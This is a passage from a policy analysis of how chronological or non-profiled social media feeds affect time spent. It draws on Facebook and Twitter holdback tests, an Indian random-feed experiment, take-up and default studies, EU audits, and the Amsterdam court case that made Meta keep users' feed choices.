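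Joshua Tucker, who helped lead the Meta project, told Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* that the results might have been different if people had spent two years on a different feed instead of three months, or if there had been no election at the time. He was talking about political attitudes, but the same caution applies to how much time people spend on the app. They might get used to the new feed and return to their old level of use, or they might slowly lose interest.

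The largest gap in the evidence is on young users. Participants in the X survey were about 50 on average, and Wang and colleagues excluded anyone under 18. Findings about a 50-year-old who reads the news on X may not apply to a 14-year-old on TikTok, who may follow hardly anyone and whose friends are all on the same app.

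## Company tests, random feeds and simulations

The outside experiments lasted three months at most, and all relied on volunteers. A platform can test a simpler feed on far more people for far longer without asking them to do anything. It usually does this with a holdback, a randomly chosen group of users whom the company keeps on an older version of the product after everyone else has moved to a new one.

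### How a holdback works

Suppose an app with ten million users is about to introduce a ranked feed. Its engineers pick 100,000 users at random to stay on the chronological feed and give everyone else the ranked one. The app already logs visits, so the company can compare the two groups a week or five years later. Only chance decided who got which feed, and both groups live through the same elections and holidays, so a large, lasting gap in visits almost certainly comes from the feed.

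A test's length matters because people's first reaction to a change can mislead. Companies typically decide whether to launch a feature after a test of one or two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who describe two cases in which the early result later reversed. Facebook removed some quality terms, such as the one that demotes clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month the app was showing those users about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, and watch time fell 0.5% in three weeks. By three months, it had risen above that of the holdout group.

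The company also keeps improving the ranked feed while the holdback runs, so a gap measured in year five reflects five years of improvements as well as the original change. That makes it useful for judging mandates, because someone who opts out in 2027 gives up the ranked feed as it is in 2027.

### Facebook's leaked test

In 2018 Facebook gave some users a semi-chronological feed. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users' time on the app had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. For someone who spends 30 minutes a day on Facebook, 3% is less than a minute a day. In the 2020 election experiment, time spent fell by about a fifth over three months. A decline that grows over weeks would explain part of the difference, and so would the unusually heavy use among participants in the 2020 experiment.

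Facebook did not publish its test, and the public knows about its 2018 work on ranking from documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked in 2021. Accounts of those documents conflict. Kantrowitz (2021), in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*, reported on an internal paper about a test from February 2018. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) quotes his main findings. A researcher had almost completely switched off ranking for 0.05% of users, which would be about a million people. They engaged much less and hid 50% more posts. They also saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented on them. Yet they spent more time scrolling in search of something interesting, and Facebook earned more from the adverts they saw as they scrolled.

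Dean Eckles, an MIT researcher who once worked at Facebook, read the internal paper and described it to a US Senate subcommittee. He wrote in *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking* (Eckles, 2021) that time on Facebook rose along with revenue. That contradicts the 3% fall, unless the two accounts describe different tests or different periods of the same test. The internal paper's author had warned that some effects might reverse as users removed friends, left groups or came to expect less of Facebook and visited less often. Another leaked document, a staff presentation dated 6 May 2018 and published by Gizmodo, supports a fall. Its author wrote that usage "immediately drops" wherever Facebook disables ranking, and called the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal".

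A fall therefore seems more likely than a rise, but the 3% figure is not a reliable estimate of its size. Employees wrote these documents for colleagues, so they had little reason to shape them for lawmakers. But the accounts give no margins of error, and Eckles cautions that important details of the test are missing. The conflict also shows that time spent is a weak measure of whether a feed makes someone's day better or calmer, because people may scroll for longer when the feed is full of rubbish.

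The presentation also helps explain why the feed was so poor: "The better the ranking algorithm, the lower the cost of 'bad' friendships." When ranking hides uninteresting posts, users can accept friend requests out of politeness without filling their feeds with those posts. Without ranking, the posts of all these acquaintances appear. A ten-day test measures the feed before users have had time to remove them as friends.

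### Twitter's long test and the workshop

Twitter's holdback gave people that time, because it began in 2016, when the company introduced its ranked timeline, and was still running five years later. Bandy and Lazovich (2023), in *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, studied the holdback's records for November 2021. Cunningham and colleagues interpret the results as showing that users in the chronological group had about 38% fewer impressions a day than users with the ranked timeline. An impression is one post shown to one user.

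The paper was mainly about posts that are insulting but break no rule. Their share of the chronological timeline was about 8% higher in relative terms, but people on it saw about 38% fewer posts overall, so they saw about a third fewer insulting ones (0.62 × 1.08 = 0.67). An auditor who measured only the share would rate the chronological feed as worse, while a parent who cared about the number of insults a child reads would prefer it.

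The gap is still there after five years, so novelty can't explain it. The result also looks quite different from that of Gauthier and colleagues, who moved X users off the ranked feed for seven weeks and found a small, statistically insignificant fall in engagement. Both the measures and the people differ. The ranked timeline had never shaped the follow lists of users who had been in the holdback since 2016, so in that respect they resemble new users more than people who opt out later.

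Impressions don't measure time spent, however, and if the average covered only people who still used Twitter in November 2021, it would miss anyone who had left out of boredom and so understate the loss. Twitter also controlled the data, which outsiders can't check. Even so, the paper is more trustworthy than the company's earlier publicity because it has a method and covers a defined month. In 2017, when the business badly needed good news, Twitter said the ranked timeline had increased its monthly users, impressions and time spent, according to Slate's *Twitter's New Order* (2017).

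Staff from several other platforms reported the same pattern at a workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up. They said their companies had also kept groups of users on chronological feeds for long periods. Those users spent substantially less time on the app and were less likely to keep coming back, and the losses lasted for months or years. The write-up doesn't name the platforms or give their figures, so we have only the participants' accounts and can't tell how large the effect is. Those accounts are still useful because the participants came from rival companies with separate data. Cunningham and colleagues also argue for ranking by things other than engagement, so they had no obvious reason to favor engagement ranking.

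Their comparison does not isolate engagement predictions, though, because the ordinary feeds also used many other signals.

### Random posts on an Indian app

Without a personalised feed, Twitter and Facebook users can still see posts from friends or accounts they follow, but many people on apps like TikTok have no such list. The best large experiment on that kind of app is from India. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with a platform that she calls TipTop to protect its identity. It has about 200 million users and resembles TikTok, but carries text and image posts as well as videos. From February 2023, two million randomly chosen users got randomly chosen posts, while six million controls kept the personalised feed.

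The app normally represents each user's tastes as a list of numbers and recommends the posts that best match those tastes. For the treated group, it replaced the list with random numbers centered on the average user's. Someone who opened the app for devotional songs would see a feed closer to the typical mix, with more greetings and romance and an occasional angry political post.

Kalra based the results on 231,814 active users who read Hindi, because she could check the analysis of Hindi posts. Over the first month, the random feed cut their time on the app by 35%, or about two and a half hours out of seven. The number of posts they viewed fell by only 14%, from 247 to 212. Time per post therefore fell by about a quarter, which suggests that people gave up on posts sooner. On Facebook, according to Kantrowitz, people with a worse feed scrolled for longer. The number of posts viewed can be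 a poor measure of time spent, which is a reason not to read Twitter's 38% as a fall in time.

Kalra also counted toxic posts, defined as those that Google's Perspective software scored as likely to make people leave a discussion. Users saw 27% fewer of them on average, but the effect went in opposite directions for different users.

| Users, by share of toxic posts in their feed beforehand | Toxic posts seen in a month, personalised feed | Toxic posts seen in a month, random feed | Change in all posts viewed |
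|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 10 | 13 | No fall |
| Average user | 19 | 14 | −14% |
| Highest fifth | 38 | About 19 | −23% |

The random feed moved everyone's exposure to abuse towards the average, so people whose habits had kept their feeds fairly clean saw more of it. A law that requires a non-profiled feed could have the same effect on a 14-year-old whose recommendations are mostly about football and baking, unless the company filters the replacement feed.

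The users in the top row viewed about as many posts as before. Kalra suggests that they came for "good morning" messages and similar posts to forward on WhatsApp, which other apps didn't supply in the same form. Those in the bottom row could find political material elsewhere, and in a survey they reported spending more time on other platforms. This is evidence of displacement, but the survey relied on self-reports, and most of the people Kalra's team phoned did not answer the questions.

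Unlike participants in the volunteer studies, these users didn't know they were in an experiment, so they had no reason to behave differently. They had agreed to tests in the app's terms of service. Kalra says her agreement with the company put no limits on publishing the results. But outsiders can't check the data because the app is unnamed, and the paper covers only one month of an intervention that ran until the end of the year. The study's registration, *Algorithmic Drivers of Behavior on Social Media* (Kalra, 2023), listed wellbeing and digital addiction among the outcomes. The 2025 paper leaves them for later work, so we don't yet know whether users benefited from the hours they saved.

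TipTop's random feed also differed from a following feed in that users never reached the end and had not chosen what it drew from. Maya, in the earlier example, had chosen every account in her following feed on the video app and reached the end after seven minutes. The 35% fall on TipTop therefore came from less appealing posts, not from the feed running out. A following feed would change both how appealing the posts are and whether the feed runs out, and those changes could have opposite effects on use.

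The result matters for apps built on strangers' posts because the most likely replacement for their personalized feeds is another feed of strangers' posts, such as the popular videos TikTok shows Europeans who opt out. Popular videos have already appealed to some viewers, so switching to such a feed would probably reduce the time people spend by less than 35%. Eckles describes a milder test at Spotify with consistent results. Some users got podcast recommendations based on their listening history, and others got recommendations based only on demographic details such as age. The first group listened to somewhat more podcasts, from a narrower range of categories.

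### What changes when everyone switches

Like the volunteer experiments, these tests moved a small share of an app's users, whereas a mandate that changes the default moves whole populations. Let *T*(feed, *s*) be the average number of minutes a person spends on an app with a given feed when a share *s* of the other users has the chronological one. A test measures

$$T(\text{chronological},0)-T(\text{ranked},0)$$

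while the effect of moving everyone is

$$T(\text{chronological},1)-T(\text{ranked},0)$$

The two differ by *T*(chronological, 1) − *T*(chronological, 0), which is the effect on someone who already has the chronological feed when everyone else gets it too. Say people spend 50 minutes a day on the ranked feed and 40 on the chronological feed in the test, a fall of ten minutes. If the app becomes livelier once everyone has switched, they might spend 46 minutes, and the true fall would be four. If it becomes duller, they might spend 34, and the true fall would be sixteen. The test result would be the same in both cases.

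Friends' feeds could bias the figure in either direction. Eckles points out that ranking affects the person who posts as well as the person who scrolls, because showing a photograph to someone likely to comment on it makes the poster more likely to get a comment. In a holdback, Ana's feed is chronological, but her friends' ranked feeds still show her photographs to those most likely to comment, and their comments bring her back to the app. If her friends also lost their ranked feeds, she might get fewer comments and visit less, and the holdback would have understated the fall in use.

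Professional posters would deliberately adapt to a change in the feed. Eckles told the senators that politicians' staff have tailored their Twitter posts to its ranking and would change tactics if every timeline became chronological. He would not be surprised if some findings from Twitter's long test disappeared or reversed as a result. Simple rules are easier to exploit, including those for feeds of popular posts. During India's 2019 general election, Eckles and his colleagues watched groups coordinate their tweets to push dozens of political hashtags onto Twitter's list of trending topics. Such groups would have much more to gain from manipulating a non-profiled feed that millions of people used.

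People who left TipTop's random feed, or Instagram's chronological feed in 2020, could switch to apps that still had ranked feeds. New York's law also covers rival apps, so a teenager there who tires of Instagram will find TikTok's feed changed. Tests on a single app probably overstate how much use would shift to other apps under such a law, and may understate how much total time on social apps would fall.

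How much this matters depends on the kind of mandate. If an app offers a switch and 2% of its users take it, *s* stays close to zero and an ordinary test is a good guide to what happens to them. If a default covers most teenagers in a state, the same test could be badly wrong. Researchers can get closer to the effect of such a default by switching whole communities. Kalra's registered plan was to assign neighbourhoods and villages to one feed or the other, which would have captured some of the effects neighbours have on each other, but the final experiment assigned individuals.

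### A simulated switch on Twitter

Another approach is to build a model of a platform and switch everyone inside it. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, did this in October with records of the Italian debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022. Their model predicts how often each user retweets each "leader", meaning a politician, party or news outlet:

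$$\text{retweets}=\text{posts viewed}\times\text{leader's share of those views}\times\text{chance of a retweet per view}$$

The number of posts a user views depends on how much she retweeted the month before. Under the ranked feed, a leader's share of her views grows with how much the leader posts and how popular the leader is with users like her. The chance that she retweets a leader's post depends on her own record with that leader. The researchers fitted these relationships to each of 55 months. To simulate the chronological feed, they changed only how views were divided among leaders, so that a user saw posts solely from leaders she had retweeted the month before, in proportion to how much each one posted.

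An invented user, Luca, views 100 posts a month. He retweets 5% of the posts he sees from a newspaper and 40% of those from a politician. The newspaper posts four times as often, so his chronological feed shows him 80 posts from the newspaper and 20 from the politician, and he retweets 4 + 8 = 12. If a ranked feed showed him 30 from the newspaper, 40 from the politician and 30 from leaders he had never retweeted, he would retweet 1.5 + 16 + 0 = 17.5. If the ranking predicted his interests badly and the split was 50, 15 and 35, he would retweet 2.5 + 6 + 0 = 8.5. Switching to the chronological feed would therefore lower his retweets in the first case and raise them in the second.

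The full simulation also gave mixed results. When everyone switched, users made an average of 1.5 fewer retweets a month, but in about a third of the months they made more. Users in the data averaged somewhere between 11 and 52 retweets a month, so this is a fall of 3% to 13%. The audiences of different leaders also overlapped more, the result that most interested the researchers.

The model tracks real activity fairly well from month to month, with a correlation of 0.86. But that check covers only the ranked feed, because the researchers had no data from a month when Italy used a chronological one. The data also come from fewer than 10,000 people at a time, all of whom retweeted at least once in every month of the year, so casual users might react quite differently.

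Two assumptions limit what the 1.5 figure shows about use. The model assumes a user has no chance of retweeting a leader he didn't retweet the month before, which is why Luca's sums contain zeros. This leaves out any engagement a ranked feed gains by introducing people to accounts they turn out to like, so the simulation probably understates how much the feed increases engagement. The model also fixes the number of posts each user views, so it can't show whether people would spend less time on Twitter.

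The model also omits the responses that make switching everyone different from switching individuals in a test. It assumes that leaders post exactly as much as they did in reality and that one user's switch has no effect on another's retweets. In the notation above, this sets the difference between *T*(chronological, 1) and *T*(chronological, 0) to zero, with retweets in place of minutes. Its engagement figure is therefore the sum of thousands of separate switches, much as if Twitter had moved each person alone.

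## How many people use the switch when it is offered

The experiments and company tests assigned people a feed, but most of the laws only require apps to offer a choice. There are few good figures on how many people switch or later switch back, and some of the best-known ones measure something slightly different.

### Take-up on Twitter and X

Cunningham and colleagues report that between 1% and 10% of Twitter users opted out of the ranked feed, citing Milli, Belli and Hardt's *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (2021). That paper gives the same range for each of four features that Twitter turned on by default: the ranked feed, personalised push notifications, personalised emails and a filter for low-quality notifications. It doesn't give a separate figure for the feed, so the share of users who turned it off could be anywhere in that range.

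The range comes from Twitter's own records of millions of users, which makes it more reliable than a survey. But Milli and colleagues' analysis of the feed included only people who had used a single type of feed throughout the period, so it left out anyone who tried the chronological feed and switched back.

The figure was much higher on X in 2023. Before the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues began, 24% of participants said they used the chronological feed. By then X showed its two feeds as neighbouring tabs, which may have made the option easier to notice. The researchers also admitted only people who used X at least several times a month, and participants reported their habits from memory.

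Browser records from later that year suggest that the 24% is close for people like these. In the week that Wang and colleagues recorded before changing anyone's feed, 24.0% of the posts people loaded came from the ranked feed and 9.4% from the chronological one, so the chronological feed supplied about 28% of the posts in the two home feeds. But 43% of participants used both feeds that week, so a count of people who have "switched" could miss much of this use, or exaggerate it, depending on the day it was taken.

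Across the industry, take-up is usually closer to Twitter's range. Staff from most of the platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said that at most a few percent of people used any ranking control other than following accounts. These controls include muting a word or asking for fewer posts of some kind, which are much smaller steps than giving up the ranked feed. Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier studies that attribute low use to controls that are awkward or don't work well.

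Better design can greatly increase use. Platforms have introduced controls during sign-up, prompted people to use them at certain points in a visit, or put them on every post. One platform at the workshop increased participation as much as tenfold. If Australia's notification had the same effect on a switch that 2% of people would otherwise find and use, 20% would use it. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the tenfold increase was the largest anyone reported and may have been for a less drastic control.

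### The options that European and Chinese law require

The most useful figure for Australia would be the share of Europeans who have chosen a feed without profiling since the largest platforms had to offer one in 2023. It is unclear whether any platform has published this figure, or whether Chinese companies have published how many users turn recommendations off. The companies could easily count these users, because an app needs a record of each user's choice to show the right feed.

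Companies seem to disclose little about European use in the reports where such figures might be expected. *Measuring Risk* (2026), by KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, compares the risk assessments that Meta and TikTok filed under the Digital Services Act with internal documents from American lawsuits. KGI found that the assessments described safety tools but left out how many people had adopted them. According to the internal documents, often fewer than 2% of minors used such tools. That figure is for safety tools in general, not feed switches, but it suggests that a company can list many controls that hardly any teenagers use.

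### How much the default matters

Meta has compared two defaults for a control that hides the number of likes on posts. When people had to choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did, but when Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. These results come from a 2021 internal document that Massachusetts quoted in a lawsuit against the company, and Cunningham and colleagues reproduce them.

Changing the default made hidden counts almost 50 times as common. Yet about 65% of people undid Meta's choice and made the counts visible again. Twitter users were far more likely to keep the default, and at least 90% stayed with the ranked feed. People seem most likely to keep a default when they like what it gives them, or at least don't mind it.

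This is one reason not to assume that 35% of people would stay on a following feed. Someone who loses the like counts still sees the same posts, but Maya, whose following feed on the photo app runs out after ten minutes, would notice the change on her first day and have a good reason to look for the setting. On a short-video app, she might look for it within two minutes. The share who stay could easily be below 35% on apps where the replacement feed is short or dull.

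It could also be higher, especially for teenagers. Under New York's law, a 15-year-old can't turn the ranked feed back on alone. Teenagers may also be less likely to change a setting. According to internal Meta documents from 2022, cited in the same lawsuit, young users rarely changed their settings, and some found it "overwhelming" to try to change their notifications.

The like-count figures, as quoted, also don't show how old the users were, how long they had lived with each default, or how prominently Meta offered to bring the counts back. A banner saying "Show likes again?" would produce a very different result from a switch deep in a menu. The figures are good evidence that a default can have a very large effect, but 35% is only a rough guess at the equivalent figure for feeds.

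### What people say they would do

More people say in surveys that they want to leave the ranked feed than usage figures show leaving it. In a survey that Lisa Harrison cited in September's debate over the Australian plan, about one person in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations. The original paper, *Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024), used answers collected in October and November 2022 from 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, although Harrison dated the survey to 2025.

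The survey asked which option people would prefer for their social media feeds if they had the choice:

| Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Recommendations based on what they had watched or read before | 37.8% |
| Recommendations based on the choices of similar users | 18.1% |
| Content presented randomly | 19.4% |
| Don't know | 24.7% |

The third option, random posts, isn't what most laws would offer. Respondents who wanted to see their friends' posts, newest first, couldn't choose that, and random posts sound worse, so the 19.4% might understate the demand for a following feed. On the other hand, ticking a box takes little effort, and the researchers warn that people often don't do what they say they intend to. A quarter of the respondents had no preference, and they seem unlikely to look for a switch.

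People were more likely to choose the random feed if they worried about privacy, knew more about how recommendations work or disliked them. Believing that social media is harmful made no clear difference after the researchers controlled for these factors, which is a problem for laws that rely on worried users to protect themselves. Older people and those who used social media less often were also more likely to choose the random feed. The average respondent was 49, so the headline figure might overstate teenagers' interest.

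A much larger majority, 61% to 9%, supported an end to behavioural profiling "by default" in a YouGov survey of 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland. People v. Big Tech (2024), the campaign group that commissioned it, announced that 61% of EU citizens wanted feeds based on profiling switched off, but the question was about the default. Someone can support that change to the default and still turn recommendations on for herself. The poll is therefore evidence that an opt-in law would be popular in these countries, but only weak evidence of how many people would use an off switch.

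Two surveys of teenagers covered related questions, but neither covered whether they would give up the ranked feed. Euroconsumers' *Growing up online* (2025) surveyed 3,351 people aged 12 to 17 in Belgium, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain. Of these, 68% wanted more control over what appeared in their feeds, and 57% said algorithms made them spend more time on social media than they wanted. But half said algorithms saved them time and showed them relevant content, and 42% said they didn't notice algorithms shaping their feeds.

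Those answers are compatible, since a teenager can value recommendations and still want fewer of them at midnight. In the Euroconsumers survey, 89% also thought it would be useful for apps to ask minors about their interests instead of tracking them. This sounds more like a wish for a steerable feed than for no recommendations at all.

In spring 2026, 4,786 children of the same ages answered the European Commission's consultation on its planned Digital Fairness Act. *Findings from the consultation with children on The Digital Fairness Act (DFA)* (Janta, Copping and colleagues, 2026) reports that 32% liked having apps, games and algorithms decide what they saw next, 26% disliked it and 25% didn't really mind. This was the most liked feature in the question. Endless scrolling was the least popular, with 37% against it.

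The children also said what apps should do about these features, which included autoplay and notifications as well as algorithms. One in five wanted them off unless a parent approved, which is roughly New York's approach, while 28% wanted to keep them, 23% wanted to ban some and 5% wanted to ban them all. Among boys, 35% wanted to keep them, compared with 22% of girls. The children chose to take part, and 71% of them lived in Germany or Romania, so these percentages may not hold for European teenagers in general. Still, there is no sign in these answers that a large group of teenagers wants a button that turns off recommendations.

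### Drifting back to the ranked feed

Some people who do switch will change their minds. In the Scimex collection, Harrison says that Europeans who try the alternative feeds "drift back", and Jean Burgess expects most Australians to leave a feed that doesn't engage them. Both comments are plausible, but neither researcher gives figures.

Drifting back to the personalised feed doesn't always reflect what a user wants. EU DisinfoLab (2025), a group that studies online disinformation, found that Instagram's Android app returned to that feed every time someone opened it. People also had to go back to it to read their direct messages. Someone who opens the app ten times a day, with a 90% chance of remembering to switch feeds each time, would remember every time on only about one day in three (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A company could count her as having drifted back when she had only forgotten to switch.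 Dutch judges have since ordered Meta to keep such choices after users close the app, according to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026).

Gauthier and colleagues' experiment comes closest to measuring how many people stay on a chronological feed after switching to it. About 85% of participants said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed. Among those who installed a browser extension that recorded their setting, the figure was 89%. But the researchers paid participants to stay and reminded them twice. The percentages also include people who had to stay on the ranked feed and people whose assigned feed was the one they already used. The share who stay is presumably lower among unpaid users who try a chronological feed out of curiosity, but nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much lower.

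### The effect on total time

For an app's users as a whole, a simple estimate multiplies three numbers:

$$\text{fall in total time}=\text{take-up}\times\text{share who stay}\times\text{fall in their time}$$

Suppose 5% of users try the switch, half of them keep it on, and those who do spend 15% less time on the app. That 15% is between the drops of about 11% on Instagram and 21% on Facebook in the 2020 experiment. Total time on the app would then fall by 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.15, or just under 0.4%. If the average user spends 50 minutes a day on the app, that is an average drop of about 11 seconds a day.

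If the following feed is instead the default and 35% of people stay on it, as with the hidden like counts, total time falls by 0.35 × 0.15, or about 5%, which is a little over two and a half minutes a day. The default has 14 times the effect because 14 times as many people use the same feed, with the same effect on each person.

The gap would narrow if many people used a voluntary switch. If 20% of users tried it and half of them kept it on, total time would fall by 1.5%. Even if everyone who preferred random posts in the six-country survey switched permanently, total time would fall by only 2.9%.

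These sums assume that the people on the new feed are typical users, which they probably aren't. To allow for that, let *s* be the share of users who end up on the new feed, *m* the minutes they would have spent on the ranked one, *M* the average for all users, and *r* the proportional fall in their time:

$$\text{fall in total time}=s\times\frac{m}{M}\times r$$

The table shows how much different kinds of self-selection could change the result. All the figures are invented except the 35%, which comes from the like counts.

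| Who ends up on the following feed | Share of users (*s*) | Usual time compared with average (*m/M*) | Change in their time | Change in total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch: typical users | 2.5% | 1 | −15% | −0.4% |
| Switch: heavy users who want to cut down | 2.5% | 2 | −30% | −1.5% |
| Switch: enthusiasts who like the new feed better | 2.5% | 2 | +10% | +0.5% |
| Default: typical users | 35% | 1 | −15% | −5.3% |
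| Default: mostly light users, because heavy users go back | 35% | 0.5 | −10% | −1.8% |
| Default that only a parent can lift | 60% | 1 | −20% | −12% |

The fifth row shows the main worry about defaults that users can undo. Those who stay on the default may mostly be people who open the app twice a week, because someone who scrolls for three hours a day will restore the ranked feed immediately. The 35% who stay would then account for much less than 35% of the time people spend on the app. For a voluntary switch, the second and third rows are both believable, and they have opposite implications.

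In the six-country survey, lighter users were keener to leave personalised feeds, but on Twitter the people who opted out spent more time on their timelines than those who didn't. Perhaps light users dislike the ranked feed but never open the settings, while heavy users know where to find the option. If so, a notification that reaches everyone, like the one Australia plans, would lead more light users to switch than Twitter's setting did, and they would have less time on the app to cut than heavy users do.

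The Twitter result also shows that a company or regulator could easily be misled by comparing people who leave the ranked feed with those who keep it. For example, suppose people who keep it average 30 minutes a day, while those who leave it go from 60 minutes to 50. Comparing the two groups suggests that the chronological feed adds 20 minutes, when it has removed ten. Milli and colleagues found this kind of reversal when they checked such comparisons against Twitter's randomised experiments, which showed that ranking increased the time people spent. The comparisons still gave the wrong sign after adjusting for twelve characteristics, including account age and number of tweets.

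They suggest that people who opt out may be heavy users for reasons unrelated to the feed, as in the example, or may be the minority who prefer a chronological feed and use Twitter more once they have it. If the second explanation is right, the switch gave these people what they wanted and also increased their screen time.

A better test would randomise the offer. A platform could send Australia's notification to half its users a few months before the other half and compare everyone in the two groups, including people who ignored it. The difference is the intention-to-treat effect, which reflects both how many people switch and how many later switch back. Dividing it by the difference between the groups in the share of people who switched gives the average effect on people who switched because of the notification, provided the notification doesn't change how anyone else uses the app. For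 example, if average time fell by 11 seconds a day across the whole group and the notification led an extra 2.5% of people to switch, those people spent an average of just over seven minutes less on the app each day.

An effect that small is hard to detect. If use varies as much as in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 60 minutes around an average of 50, a test would need about 1.6 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding it. Adjusting for each person's earlier screen time would reduce that number. The largest apps have enough users for such a test, but outside researchers would still struggle to recruit enough people.

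## Audits, court cases and regulators' own assessments

Auditors, judges and regulators can often see company records that outside researchers can't. They have mostly used this access to check whether the switch exists and works as the law requires, and have seldom asked whether people scroll less because of it. A clean audit or a campaigner's court victory therefore doesn't show that people use the switch or that it changes how they use the app.

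### What European auditors checked

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which cover August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited the first three, and KPMG audited TikTok.

Both firms followed a standard that grew out of financial auditing. Auditors read documents, interview staff, watch a procedure and sometimes repeat it themselves. These methods suit a company's ledger, which works the same way until someone changes it. They are less suited to a recommender system because it keeps learning from new data, so a control that passed an audit may work differently two months later.

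The auditors used different methods to test compliance with Article 27, which requires a control that users can easily reach. On YouTube, EY compared the recommendations before and after changing the settings and reported that the settings influenced them, but did not say by how much. A setting would pass that test whether it changed two of the next 100 videos or 90. On Facebook and Instagram, EY inspected the apps and concluded that the control was "directly and easily accessible". Its reports on those two apps are almost identical, even though the apps differ.

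KPMG said it couldn't get enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its systems to tell whether the options had worked properly for the whole period. TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while the other platforms passed despite similar gaps. A platform may therefore get a worse result because its auditor was franker, even if its app is no worse.

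Article 38, which requires an option without profiling, is harder to audit. An auditor can easily confirm that a second feed exists, but establishing that it does no profiling is much harder, because a company could stop using one kind of data and get a similar result with another. The platform's own explanations aren't reliable either. Solarova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which TikTok attached the reason "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

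They also criticise the auditors for overlooking whether people understand the controls or notice any difference after using them. Their criticism is based only on the public versions of the reports, so the confidential annexes may describe better tests. But a regulator will learn little from the published versions about how the switch affects people.

Solarova and colleagues propose adding tests that simulate users. Members of the same team ran such tests on TikTok advertising in *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026). They set up three pairs of accounts, each with one "minor" and one "adult" who had the same interests, and collected 7,095 videos over ten days. The formal adverts that minors saw showed no sign of profiling, as the law requires. But other commercial posts, such as influencers' paid promotions, matched the minors' interests five to eight times more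 strongly than formal adverts matched the adults'. Three pairs is a very small sample, but the result shows how a platform can follow a rule about one kind of content while profiling continues through another.

An auditor could test an algorithm-off switch in much the same way. The auditor could use one account to watch football for a week and another to watch baking, then turn off profiling on both and record the next 200 videos each receives. If football makes up 24 of the first account's videos and 10 of the second's, the old viewing history is probably still affecting the feed. If the videos were independent draws from the same pool, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 80. Videos on a real feed are not fully independent, so the auditor would need many pairs of accounts, tested in the same place and at the same hour.

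### The Dutch case against Meta

A year after EY published its favourable view of Meta's controls, a judge in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, and other organisations had complained about Meta to the Irish regulator in April 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Bits of Freedom then sued in the Netherlands on 8 September without waiting for the result of that complaint. It used a fast-track procedure, citing the national election due on 29 October, and had a judgment by 2 October.

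Bits of Freedom's *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), an extract from the group's summons, describes how the apps presented the feed choice. Instagram's Android app showed only the Instagram logo, with no hint that tapping it would open other feeds. The iPhone app had a small "v" beside the words "For you". Facebook users had to go to a separate menu. The apps went back to the profiled feed whenever people closed and reopened them, even if they had chosen a different feed. The chronological feed also had a prominent arrow leading back to the profiled one.

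This was the claimant's account, but the judge accepted most of it. CADE Project's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* summarises the findings on access for each part of the two apps.

| Part of the app | How users reached the non-profiled option | Easy enough to reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram home, iPhone and web | A switch on the screen | Yes |
| Instagram home, Android | Behind the logo | No |
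| Instagram Reels | Behind a label, or visible only after swiping | No |
| Facebook home | Through a menu and a further page | No |
| Facebook Reels | No such option, only a search page | No |
| Comments on both apps | A switch on the screen | Yes |

Meta treated the search page as the alternative to Facebook's recommended videos, but the judge rejected this because a search page is not a recommender system. YouTube's nearly empty home page might face the same objection, although its search bar sits where the recommendations would otherwise be.

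Resetting the user's choice of feed was a separate breach. The judge reasoned that people who pick a non-profiled feed have usually thought about it, and that they are not deciding to undo that choice when they open Reels or close the app. DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025), a law firm's commentary, explains that the judge found it plausible that having to choose again on every visit would tire people out ("choice fatigue"), and therefore classed the reset as a manipulative design. Plausibility is enough in fast-track proceedings, so nobody had to show how many people gave up.

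The court gave Meta two weeks to make users' feed choice persist and to make it easy to reach on the four screens that had failed. Each day of delay would cost Meta €100,000, up to €5 million. The judge refused some of the group's other requests, including a "Profiled" label on the relevant screens.

The two sides disagreed widely about how long the work would take. Bits of Freedom thought two weeks was enough, since X, Bluesky and LinkedIn already remembered such choices. DSA Observatory reports that Meta told the court it needed six to twelve months. By late October Meta had revised this to the end of January, saying that the changes affected the core of both apps and needed approval from Apple and Google. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) accepted that a quick temporary fix would be riskier and suspended the order until 31 December, so the old interface was still in place when people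 voted.

Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, about 14 weeks after the judgment. Australia's minister will probably hear similar warnings about feasibility, and this case is a useful comparison. But the first version had faults, and Meta said about 4% of users would not see it until mid-March. Bits of Freedom put Facebook's Dutch users at 9.9 million, so 4% would be nearly 400,000 people on that app alone.

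On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) raised the maximum penalty to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the original limit after 50 days and then had no further financial reason to comply. It would reach the new limit after 100 days. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million.

Bits of Freedom also argued that the small "v" was too obscure, but the appeal court thought it plausible that users would recognise it as the usual symbol for a drop-down menu. The judges relied on argument, although a company could easily test this by asking a hundred people to find the other feed.

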